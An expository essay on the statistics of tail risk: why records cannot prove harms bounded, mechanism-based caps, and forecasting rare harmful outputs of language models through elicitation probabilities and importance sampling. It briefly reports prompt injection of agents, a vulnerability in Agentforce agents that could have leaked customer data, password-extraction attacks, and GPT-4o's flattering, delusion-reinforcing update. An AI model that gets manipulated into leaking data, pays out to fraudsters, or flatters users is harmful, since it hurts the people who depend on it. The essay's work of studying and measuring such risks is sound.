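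If a procedure wrongly declares an unbounded harm bounded no more than 5% of the time, letting ε shrink towards zero shows that it can't correctly declare a bounded harm bounded more than 5% of the time either. An analyst could do as well by ignoring the data and declaring harms bounded at random 5% of the time.

This proof works only if the contaminating events have no size limit. If they all had the same size M, G would also be bounded, with an endpoint of M. That version instead proves that no method can put a reliable number on the endpoint. For any method that calculates a finite upper limit from a record, we can choose M well above the limits it usually gives for records from F, and make events of size M so rare that the record probably contains none. The true endpoint is then M, and the calculated limit is almost certainly too low. A finite limit therefore has no guaranteed chance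 of being right, not even 1%, unless the analyst restricts the possible distributions.

Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, works through a 1956 theorem by R. R. Bahadur and L. J. Savage and notes that it extends to a distribution's endpoint, its largest possible value. The theorem also covers analysts who collect data until they are satisfied, as long as they eventually stop. Seismologists face the same difficulty when they try to estimate the largest possible earthquake.

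### What contamination does to the mean

Bahadur and Savage were mainly concerned with the mean. For harms, which can't be less than zero, their result implies that a record can support a lower limit on the mean but not an upper limit without further assumptions.

Suppose that F has a mean of $10,000 per incident. If one incident in 30,000 instead costs $1 billion, these rare incidents add $33,333 to the mean, raising it to about $43,300. More than three-quarters of the expected cost then comes from incidents that have a 95% chance of being absent from a record of 1,500. An insurer that set its premium from a record without them would charge less than a quarter of the expected cost. If the rare incidents cost $1 trillion each, the mean is about $33 million, and the chance that the record contains none of them is still 95%.

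A known cap on harm limits the mean in principle, but the limit may be too loose to help much. Suppose that none of 1,500 incidents killed anyone. At the 95% confidence level, this rules out only a frequency of deadly incidents above about 1 in 500. World population caps the toll of each at about 8 billion, so the record alone is compatible with a mean as high as 16 million deaths per incident. That figure is implausible, but rejecting it requires knowledge of how the incidents happen.

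A random sample of people can't rule out that one person in a billion is a million kilometres tall. People still estimate average height because biology limits how tall anyone can be, so one objection is that the argument about records proves too much. But the limit on height comes from outside the sample, and many AI harms have no agreed limit.

### Frequency without size

The sceptics' proofs still allow some useful conclusions. Suppose that 1,500 independent incidents come from one continuous distribution. Whatever its shape, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the chance of any one future incident exceeding the largest so far is below about 1 in 500. The next 1,500 incidents also have exactly a 50% chance of setting a new record, because the largest of all 3,000 is equally likely to fall in either half.

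Estimating how far a new record will exceed the old one is much harder. Beirlant and Devroye (1999), in *On the impossibility of estimating densities in the extreme tail*, proved that no method can reliably estimate the probability density of the largest of n events for every distribution, however large n becomes. If conditions stay the same, the largest of the next n events has the same density. The result therefore applies to the finite-horizon maximum (the largest event expected within a stated future period) when that period brings as many events as the record contains. Novak (2009), in *Lower bounds to the accuracy of sample maximum estimation*, reached a similar conclusion about the maximum's cumulative distribution.

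Beirlant and Devroye's theorem holds even among perfectly smooth distributions with a single peak. These have no gap like the one in G between ordinary losses and billion-dollar ones, so excluding G as unrealistic because of its gap does not answer the contamination proof.

Even the chance of breaking the record is hard to estimate precisely. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, showed that no estimator can get this chance right to within an arbitrarily small percentage for every distribution, however long the record. Their basic construction is a tail whose probability halves at each step. Each step's probability is split between two neighbouring values, with either a quarter or three-quarters going to the lower one. If the largest event so far is at the lower value, the analyst can't tell which split is correct, and the chance of a larger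 event is 1.4 times as high in one case as in the other. With more data, the same ambiguity recurs at larger values.

An error of that size would rarely matter to an insurer or a regulator. But the construction shows that a slightly uneven tail is enough to make every estimator fail, even without freak events.

### The asymmetry between thin and heavy tails

Taleb argues that a heavy tail is more likely to be mistaken for a thin one than the reverse. The largest events in a heavy tail are rare, so it can look thin for a long time, while a thin tail almost never produces an enormous event that would make it look heavy.

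A record without huge losses is only weak evidence for a thin tail, whereas a single huge loss is strong evidence against one. In the earlier worked example, the threshold and scale are both $1 million. If a record contains ten exceedances from the heavy tail, with ξ = 0.7, there is about a one in four chance that all ten are below $5.6 million, a level that only 1% of exceedances pass if the tail is exponential. In that case, an analyst would see no reason to reject the exponential model. But a single loss of $100 million would be enough to reject it, since the model makes a loss of that size practically impossible.

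A huge event doesn't show a harm to be unbounded either. A loss of $100 million rules out an exponential tail with a scale of $1 million, but the true distribution could be a power law that stops at $1 trillion. The contamination proof also works in reverse. An analyst can take any unbounded distribution and cut it off so far out that the record almost certainly wouldn't have reached the cut. The shortened distribution is bounded but nearly always yields the same record, so any procedure that reliably classified the original as unbounded would wrongly classify the shortened version as unbounded too.

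| Claim about a harm | Can a record refute it? | Can a record prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| No event can exceed $100 million | Yes, with one larger event | No |
| Some events can exceed $100 million | No | Yes, with one larger event |
| The harm has a finite endpoint | No | No |
| The harm has no endpoint | No | No |

The sceptical view is therefore correct that records can never show a harm to be bounded, but this does not support the conclusion that the harm is unbounded. Treating a harm as unbounded until a limit is proven is a precaution, which needs its own justification.

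### Whether an endless record would settle it

Under a weaker standard, the analyst only has to get the answer right eventually. After each new event, the analyst guesses whether the distribution has some property, and may change the guess at any time. The property is decidable in the limit if some rule for guessing makes only finitely many errors, with probability 1, whatever the distribution. In *A Topological Criterion for Hypothesis Testing*, Dembo and Peres (1994) gave a general condition for when such a rule exists. This standard is weaker than a confidence statement because the analyst never has to know that the last error has passed.

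Some properties that can't be tested in a finite sample meet this weaker standard. Donoho showed that data can't confirm that a distribution has only one peak, but *Almost sure classification of densities* (Devroye and Lugosi, 2002) describes a rule that eventually gets the answer right. A simple rule also works for whether harm stays below a fixed cap, such as $100 million. The analyst guesses that no event can exceed the cap, and permanently reverses that guess if one does. If larger events have any positive probability, one will eventually occur.

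Boundedness fails even this test. Devroye and Lugosi prove that no rule can decide in the limit whether a distribution has some finite endpoint, even if the analyst knows that it has a single peak. Their proof constructs a distribution to defeat any given rule:

1. Start with a bounded distribution. A successful rule must eventually settle on "bounded", so wait until it has very probably done so.
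2. Replace the extreme top of the distribution with an unbounded piece. Make the piece so improbable that the events up to this point would very probably have been the same.
3. The rule must now eventually settle on "unbounded". Wait until it has very probably done so, then replace an even smaller part of the top with a bounded piece.
4. Repeat these changes forever, making each one much less probable than the last.

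The successive distributions converge to a limiting distribution. If the rule is applied to events drawn from that limit, it has a probability of at least one half of switching between "bounded" and "unbounded" forever.

Devroye and Lugosi add that a similar argument applies to whether the mean is finite.

Even when a property is decidable in the limit, that is little use with a short record. Suppose that one event in 30,000 exceeds the $100 million cap. The rule's guess that no event can exceed the cap will stay wrong until the first one does, which typically takes about 21,000 events, or roughly 14 times the number in MIT's tracker. The rule therefore gives no warning before the first such loss, which is when most planners would want one.

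### The reply from extreme value theory

Defenders of tail estimation can accept all these proofs because they never claimed to estimate tails without assumptions. They assume that the tail is regular, which lets them extrapolate from moderate events to much larger ones.

Mossel and Ohannessian regard their own theorem as a reason to make assumptions of this kind, and they show that a strong enough assumption solves the problem. An analyst who knows that the probability falls by the same factor at every step only has to estimate that factor from the data to calculate the chance of any larger event.

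But the theorems of extreme value theory require weaker regularity than an analyst needs in practice. The theorem behind the generalized Pareto distribution, which Drees, Ferreira and de Haan (2004) state formally, concerns thresholds that rise towards the endpoint. The contaminated distribution G meets that condition because it is a pure power law above $1 billion, so a generalized Pareto distribution describes it exactly there. The analyst, however, has only the losses below $10 million.

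To exclude G, the analyst has to assume that the tail is regular from the chosen threshold all the way up. The goodness-of-fit tests that Clauset and colleagues recommend can check this assumption only within the range of the data, not above the largest event, where it matters most for an endpoint.

The assumption can still be reasonable. The death toll of 9/11 and the hacking losses of late 2018 were both compatible with tails fitted to other events. This supports the assumption for terrorism and data breaches, where large events seem to arise in much the same way as small ones. An analyst who extends it to AI needs some reason to think that the worst incidents will also be larger versions of familiar ones.

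### Dragon kings

Sornette, whose work on data breaches provides some of the best evidence for smooth tails, also coined the term "dragon king" for the exceptions, which are extreme events produced by a different mechanism from the rest. One of his examples is Paris, which is much larger than one would expect from the sizes of other French cities. The "king" refers to monarchs whose wealth doesn't fit the pattern among their subjects.

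Sornette argues that such events may be more predictable than ordinary extremes, because a distinct mechanism can give warning signs. But an analyst would have to look for those signs in the system itself, since the sizes of earlier events may not contain them.

The usual way to look for a dragon king is to fit a tail to the smaller events and check whether the largest is too big to fit it. Clauset and Woodard's calculation for 9/11 was a test of this type, and it gave no reason to think the attack was a dragon king. But the test only works after a dragon king has happened, because until then the record looks the same whether or not one is possible.

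A simple model of a spreading fault shows how AI could produce one. Suppose a fault in one AI agent can pass to other agents that use its output. In most systems, each affected agent passes the fault to an average of 0.5 others, with the number following a Poisson distribution. The average fault then affects two agents in total, and the largest of 1,500 such faults would typically affect only about 20, so an analyst would see a smooth, thin tail.

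Now suppose one fault in 30,000 starts in a network of a million agents where each affected agent passes it to 1.5 others on average. Such a fault has about a 58% chance of taking off. If it does, it spreads until it runs short of new agents, affecting roughly 580,000. The critical value is an average of one onward transmission per agent, and the sizes of the 1,500 small faults contain no information about how many systems are above that value.

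This case is invented, but parts of it are real. Most deployments depend on the few model providers that Trout and colleagues describe, so a shared defect wouldn't have to spread from one firm to the next to affect many of them. That makes a second mechanism plausible on some pathways, but it doesn't show that one exists. It also has little bearing on pathways such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy for one customer at a time.

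Nor can MIT's ratings settle the question, because a dragon king would receive the same top rating as a much smaller catastrophe.

Records can help estimate how often incidents happen in ways that nobody has recorded before. The Good–Turing estimator, which Mossel and Ohannessian discuss, estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind as the share of recorded incidents that are the only one of their kind. If 30 incidents out of 1,500 were one-offs, the estimate would be 2%. The estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides incidents into kinds, and the method is most accurate when there are many rare kinds. A high estimate would be a reason to distrust any tail fitted to the familiar kinds, but it would not indicate how much damage a new kind could do.

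## The view that limits come from knowing the mechanism

An analyst who wants to know how much damage an unfamiliar kind of incident could do has to study the system in which it would happen. People who take this approach treat an upper limit as a claim about causes. The limit depends on what an incident can reach, how it can spread and what eventually stops it, and an analyst can study all three before any incident occurs. The sceptics already accept one such limit, the biological limit on human height.

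### The largest database

Data breaches are a simple case because a thief can't copy more records than a database holds. Wheatley and colleagues say that the largest existing exposure therefore determines the largest possible breach. An insurer can ask its customers how many records they store and how they divide those records between systems. The answers would give evidence of a limit that the breach record lacks, since models with and without a limit fitted past hacks about equally well.

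A limit of this kind can go out of date quickly. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) reports strong statistical evidence of a maximum breach size, but Wheatley and colleagues argue that this maximum should rise as companies store more data. They cite a Microsoft estimate that there would be 50 times as much data online in 2020 as in 2016. A limit based on the largest database in 2016, even if correct then, could have been far too low by 2020.

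The limit also holds only if the breach stays inside one database. In one survey that Wheatley and colleagues cite, 44% of 600 firms had suffered a significant breach through a vendor. If a vendor has access to fifty clients' databases, the relevant limit is their combined size. So the analyst needs to know how the databases are connected as well as how large they are.

### World population and war deaths

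A conflict cannot kill more people than the world's population. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) builds this cap into its estimate of how deadly wars can be. Its data cover 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The tail looks like a power law with an infinite mean, but the cap means the true mean must be finite.

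An ordinary generalized Pareto fit doesn't solve the problem. No war has come close to the cap, so the fit produces a positive ξ and no endpoint. Cirillo and Taleb's solution has four steps:

1. **Put the death tolls on one scale.** Multiply each toll by the ratio of the 2015 world population, 7.2 billion, to the population at the time. The Second World War's 73 million deaths become about 228 million.
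2. **Remove the cap.** Transform each toll Y with the formula φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L)), where L is the lowest toll considered and H is the cap of 7.2 billion. As Y approaches H, φ(Y) goes to infinity.
3. **Fit the tail.** The transformed tolls have no upper limit, so a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive ξ is now a legitimate model for them.
4. **Reverse the transformation.** This turns the fitted tail back into a distribution of real death tolls, all of them below H.

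The transformation hardly changes tolls far below the cap but greatly stretches those near it:

| War | Deaths, scaled to 2015 | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 228 million | 231 million |
| Three Kingdoms, China (3rd century) | 1.35 billion | 1.50 billion |
| Hypothetical war | 7.1 billion | 30.8 billion |

Above a threshold of 145,000 scaled deaths, the estimate of ξ is 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13. After reversing the transformation, Cirillo and Taleb get a mean of 36.9 million deaths per conflict above the threshold, compared with 17.7 million for the conflicts in the record. They call the higher figure the "shadow" mean because it can't be seen in the data alone. The ratio depends on the threshold, and they summarise it as at least 1.5. The shadow mean is higher because the fitted tail allows for wars much worse than any so far.

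Historical death tolls are often little more than guesses. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people, or perhaps a tenth as many. Cirillo and Taleb therefore refitted the tail to 100,000 resampled versions of the data. The estimate of ξ was 1 or below in less than 0.5% of them, so the evidence for a very heavy tail is much firmer than any single death toll.

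The cap makes the mean finite but makes the tail only slightly less dangerous. With Cirillo and Taleb's fitted values, about 0.60% of conflicts above the threshold would kill more than a billion people, compared with 0.63% without the cap. Lowering the cap to 720 million deaths would reduce the mean by only about 60%. A tenfold reduction would require a cap of about 23 million, a tenth of the Second World War's scaled toll.

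### How the tail approaches the cap

The method also requires an assumption about what happens just below the cap, where there are no data. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same transformation to epidemics. In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) objects that nothing about epidemics justifies it. Many other formulas would also keep every death toll below the world's population, and they give different answers.

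Corral compared several of them, using a tail index of 0.62 and a cap of 8 billion. The last three models in the table have no strict cap, but large tolls become exponentially less likely beyond a chosen scale.

| Model of the tail | Mean deaths in epidemics that kill more than 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| Power law, cut off sharply at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
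| Power law, fading out at a scale of 4 billion | 12.5 million |
| Power law, fading out at a scale of 800 million | 6.6 million |
| Power law, fading out at a scale of 80 million | 2.7 million |
| Average of the recorded epidemics | 14.0 million |

The means differ by a factor of ten, and the record is too short to distinguish most of these models. The first two are nearly identical below a billion deaths, and a record of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including an epidemic that deadly.

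The transformation gives the highest mean in the table because it concentrates probability just below the cap. In the war fit, for example, about one conflict in 1,200 above the threshold would kill more than 7 billion of the 7.2 billion people alive. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, presented the transformation as smoother than a sharp cut-off and expected it to give a lower mean, but in Corral's simulations it gave a higher one.

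He concludes that calculating a mean from such data is pointless. He also argues that world population is a poor upper limit, because a disease may die out long before it reaches everyone. In one simple model, an infection spreads along the branches of a tree, and each case infects one other on average. The size of the largest outbreaks grows with the square of the number of levels in the tree, while the population grows exponentially. A tree that doubles at each of 20 levels has about a million people on its last level, but its largest outbreaks would number in the hundreds, give or take a constant factor. Understanding how the infection spreads could therefore let an analyst set a much lower limit than the number of people exposed.

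### A fraud limited by one account

Some of the ways AI can cause harm have a maximum loss low enough to be useful. Suppose an AI agent pays a household's bills from an account that holds $20,000, and the bank refuses any payment above the balance. A fraudster who tricks the agent can steal at most $20,000. An analyst can know this limit without having seen any frauds, whereas detecting it statistically might take hundreds of them.

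The conclusion still depends on details of the account. The limit is higher if the agent can use an overdraft, move money from a linked savings account or apply for a loan, or if the household tops up the account before noticing the theft.

The limit also covers only one account, while a single attack may hit many. If the same trick works on 100,000 agents whose accounts each hold $20,000, the total loss could reach $2 billion. Trout and colleagues report a vulnerability that affected every agent built on Agentforce, a Salesforce product, and could have leaked customer data. Researchers have also demonstrated malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next, so far only as a proof of concept. Researchers found most of the known flaws of this sort before anyone had exploited them at scale, so the evidence shows that such attacks are possible but is of little use for estimating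 how common they will be.

Taleb and Cirillo describe the same problem in reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Each contract has a maximum claim, but a reinsurer may hold many contracts on the same source of risk, and its largest possible loss is then the sum of their maximum claims.

### Many capped losses at once

The clearest example of a shared source of risk is an AI model that many firms depend on. Trout and colleagues name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three providers that serve over 80% of deployments, so at least one of them must serve more than a quarter.

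Consider an insurer with 4,000 customers spread across providers in the same proportions. Each policy pays at most $10 million, and each customer has a 1% chance per year of a loss that large. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 40 claims a year, costing $400 million, and the total will practically never exceed $700 million. If the losses instead come from failures at the providers, the expected annual cost is still $400 million, but one failure can produce more than 1,000 claims and cost over $10 billion.

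No individual claim is larger in the second case than in the first. An analyst who recorded severity by customer would find that the distribution ends at $10 million in both cases, and would have no reason to expect a loss a thousand times larger.

A shared failure can be a change in a model's behaviour as well as an outage. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Every business using the updated model would have received the same change in behaviour.

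Several things could keep the loss below its theoretical maximum. Trout and colleagues note that providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. But the backups may not be fully separate, because three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing infrastructure the agents run on. The report also says that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents relies on the same three model providers. The 80% figure is good evidence of concentration but too coarse to give an upper limit in dollars.

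For now, insurers protect themselves by excluding large failures of upstream providers and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. These terms cap what the insurer pays, but customers bear the rest of the loss, so the total loss to society is unchanged.

### When the argument for a cap is wrong

The main objection to limits based on mechanisms is that the reasoning behind them may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

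P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose that engineers put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million, and that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument has a serious flaw. The overall probability then depends on how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |
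| 1 in 100 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 101 in a million |

Even in the top row, the possibility of a flaw doubles the risk. In the bottom row, it accounts for 99% of the risk, so lowering the engineers' own estimate would hardly reduce the total.

If an argument for a strict cap on harm is sound, a loss above the cap is impossible. But if the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1% chance of a loss above the cap, the probability of such a loss is one in 100,000. Knowing the mechanism can therefore show that a loss above the cap is very unlikely, but not that it is impossible.

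To gauge how often careful arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite research on biomedical papers. That research estimates that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted, though error rates may differ between fields.

Their most relevant example is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Despite their expertise and strong reasons to be careful, their upper estimate was just over half the actual yield.

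A longer argument has more places to go wrong. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. Two researchers did find a gap in the argument, after the accelerator had run for five years: observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In this case, the corrected analysis lowered the estimate to below one in a trillion.

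*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly criticizes a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10^−40, because nobody can be that confident in the assumptions behind the number.

The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is usually harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. In the table, it changes the answer by a factor of 50. The formula works better for exposing overconfidence than for producing a usable probability.

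### Testing a mechanism in parts

Defenders of this approach can reply that testing each part of the argument separately can reduce the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For the household account, the theory is that the bank never pays out more than the balance. The model is that the agent can reach only this account, and the calculation is just the balance. The model is probably the weakest part, because someone may have given the agent access to a second account and forgotten about it.

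The bank can test the refusal of excessive payments directly. If testers make 3,000 varied attempts to overdraw a test account and all of them fail, the bank can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one such attempt in 1,000 would succeed. A real attacker may try something the testers didn't think of, so the figure applies only to attempts like theirs. But the bank can get this figure without anyone losing money, whereas a tail estimate requires data on real losses. Wheatley and colleagues see this as an advantage of cyber risk over natural disasters, since companies can stage attacks on their own systems.

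Near misses provide evidence too. When the 2011 tsunami struck Japan, the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant kept one external power line working and avoided the total blackout that hit its neighbour, Fukushima Daiichi. A list of disasters would leave Daini out, but an engineer can use its near miss to estimate how often the last line would also fail.

A second, independent safeguard reduces the risk much further. Suppose the agent's software has a payment limit separate from the bank's check, and each fails once in 1,000 attacks. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million attacks. But if one attack in 10,000 exploits a fault that disables both, such as a stolen administrator password, the chance of a breach is about 101 in a million. Almost all the remaining risk then comes from the shared fault, which testing each safeguard separately would not reveal.

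Researchers disagree somewhat over how well this has worked in practice. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers were rating nuclear accidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite having very little data, partly because they employed engineers and inspected plants. Wheatley and colleagues, also writing about nuclear power, recommend detailed analysis of how a system can fail but don't expect it to capture the absolute level of risk.

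The approach is most convincing when someone can list everything an incident could reach and check that the list is complete. This is nearly possible for a payment agent with one account. If an agent can obtain new credentials, write its own software or recruit other agents, the list can change during the incident, and tests of the original safeguards would not cover what the agent had gained.

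## The view that tests of AI models can replace a long record

Testers can probe both the AI model and the safeguards around it. A developer can send a model 100,000 queries before release, repeat one query 10,000 times, and put the same queries to the next version, whereas nobody can rerun the last century of floods or wars. On this view, a short incident record matters less for AI than for other hazards, because analysts can generate as much data as their budgets allow.

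Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models receive billions a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but it would occur about a hundred times in ten billion user prompts. Testers therefore have to extrapolate too, although they start with more informative data.

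### How close each query comes to failure

A language model's answers are partly random, so a model may refuse the same request 999 times and comply once. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model responds to it with a specified behaviour. Testers can measure this probability even for queries that nearly always get a safe answer, much as a hydrologist can record a river's height in years without a flood.

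*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much testers can miss if they look at only one answer per query. In the experiment, five open models with safety training received 313 harmful requests, none disguised to trick the model, and an automated judge rated the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 answers each |
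|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to forecast how dangerous the worst query will be after release. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their method has five steps, with natural logarithms throughout:

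1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate for each the share of queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
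5. Extend the line to the point where S = 1/n, with n the number of queries expected after release. The score there is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and converting it back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The result is a forecast of the "worst-query risk", the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

The conversion in the second step removes the upper limit of 1 on a probability, much as Cirillo and Taleb's transformation removed the cap on war deaths.

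Fitting a straight line amounts to assuming that the scores have an exponential tail, with ξ = 0. Extreme value theory allows this type of tail, but it allows others too. Jones and colleagues motivate the choice by analogy with the training of language models, where errors fall in a regular way as developers add computing power. The sceptics' argument therefore still applies, because the method needs the tail to stay regular beyond the largest observation. But Jones and colleagues could check that assumption by generating more queries.

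Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000 and the tenth-highest is 1 in a million, with the rest of the top ten on the line between them. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.69 to the score, which halves the exponent when p is written as a power of ten:

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
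|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 10^−6, or 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 10^−3, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.24 | 10^−1.5, or 3% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.55 | 10^−0.75, or 18% |

A tester who took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would have had less than a 0.2% chance of seeing the behaviour. But if users send 100,000 such queries once each, the chance that at least one produces it is about 75%. That chance is higher than 18% because many other queries each add a small chance.

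The slope is uncertain because it is fitted to only ten scores. The fitted line gives a worst-query risk of 18% at 100,000 queries, but the risk is about 34% if the scores rise a third faster than the line and about 6% if they rise a third slower.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude that would not refuse wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers split these into test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the actual value for the worst query in the deployment set. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most experiments, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any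 answers.

The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a lognormal distribution to all the queries. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, since a developer who gets an underestimate may release a dangerous model.

Some of the forecasts were far off. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the rest must have averaged at least 3.5, a factor of about 3,000. However, most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error was below 2 percentage points.

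The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, 86% within one order of magnitude, but only for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The 72% figure covers every combination of sizes, including tests of just 100 queries.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to what a developer would want to know, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of dangerous information. In cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some deployment query did, the forecast gave the correct warning 75% of the time.

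These are good results for a method that uses ten data points. One complaint about the forecasts of data breaches and terrorism was that researchers could check them against only one outcome or none, whereas here they could check against thousands. But the deployment sets were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, and a developer may need to extrapolate by a factor of a million, from 1,000 queries to a billion.

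### Making rare answers common

Measuring elicitation probabilities can require many samples. If a harmful answer comes up once in 10,000 tries, 500 answers will probably contain none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the number of answers needed by using importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare events. The tester draws answers from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

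To make the altered model, the researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing requests, and partly remove it. They draw k answers from this model and use a judge to set h to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The estimate for the original model is:

p̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p_original(x) / p_altered(x)

The ratio compares how likely the two models are to give the answer x. If 250 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, then each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. The 250 answers add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

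The alteration has to be mild, because a strongly altered model gives many harmful answers but few that the original would give. A few answers with large ratios can then dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore tune the strength of the alteration, blend the two models, and sometimes let the original take over after the first few words.

On the same 313 requests, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities near 1 in 10,000. Estimates for even rarer answers were harder to check because 10,000 ordinary answers often contained two or fewer harmful ones.

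The method requires access to a model's internal workings, which most outside testers of commercial models don't have. The judge also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times will appear to do so about ten times as often as it does.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton began this line of work in 2024 by posing the problem of "low-probability estimation", which is to estimate the chance that a random input makes a model produce a given word when that chance is too small for ordinary sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, work on probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting a very rare event into a chain of more common ones. If there are eight stages and each has a 1 in 10 chance given the one before, the chance of passing all eight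 is 1 in 100 million, but the tester only has to estimate chances of about 1 in 10.

In the paper's experiments on very small models, its own method usually did better than an older one by Wu and Hilton when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably choose the older method.

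*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also adapts rare-event methods to language models, on the grounds that behaviour too rare to show up in testing will still occur when a model has very many users.

### When users differ from testers

Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in the test and the queries after release come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when they don't. For each substance, one model wrote all their queries, following one set of instructions. Real users have many different purposes, and attackers change their approach when it fails.

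Even small changes in a request's wording can change the risk of a harmful answer. In the importance-sampling study, another AI model reworded 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not designed to make the requests more effective, but for one request, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. A tester who tried only the original wording would have underestimated that chance by a factor of about 200,000.

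They then pooled the 7,725 rewordings and used a random 30% to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but this was an easy test. The deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and a random split would put rewordings of almost every request in both sets.

Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of chatbot conversations and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. A change in users could not explain the error, because the test and deployment prompts came from the same collection.

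One possible cause is a kind of query so rare that the test contains no examples of it. Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation in a game where the model has to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. This is a small example of the sceptics' contamination proof, because most of the tests would have looked the same if the attacks had not existed. Schwarzer and Niekum also conclude that no forecaster can predict the scores of rare queries if the common ones carry little information about them.

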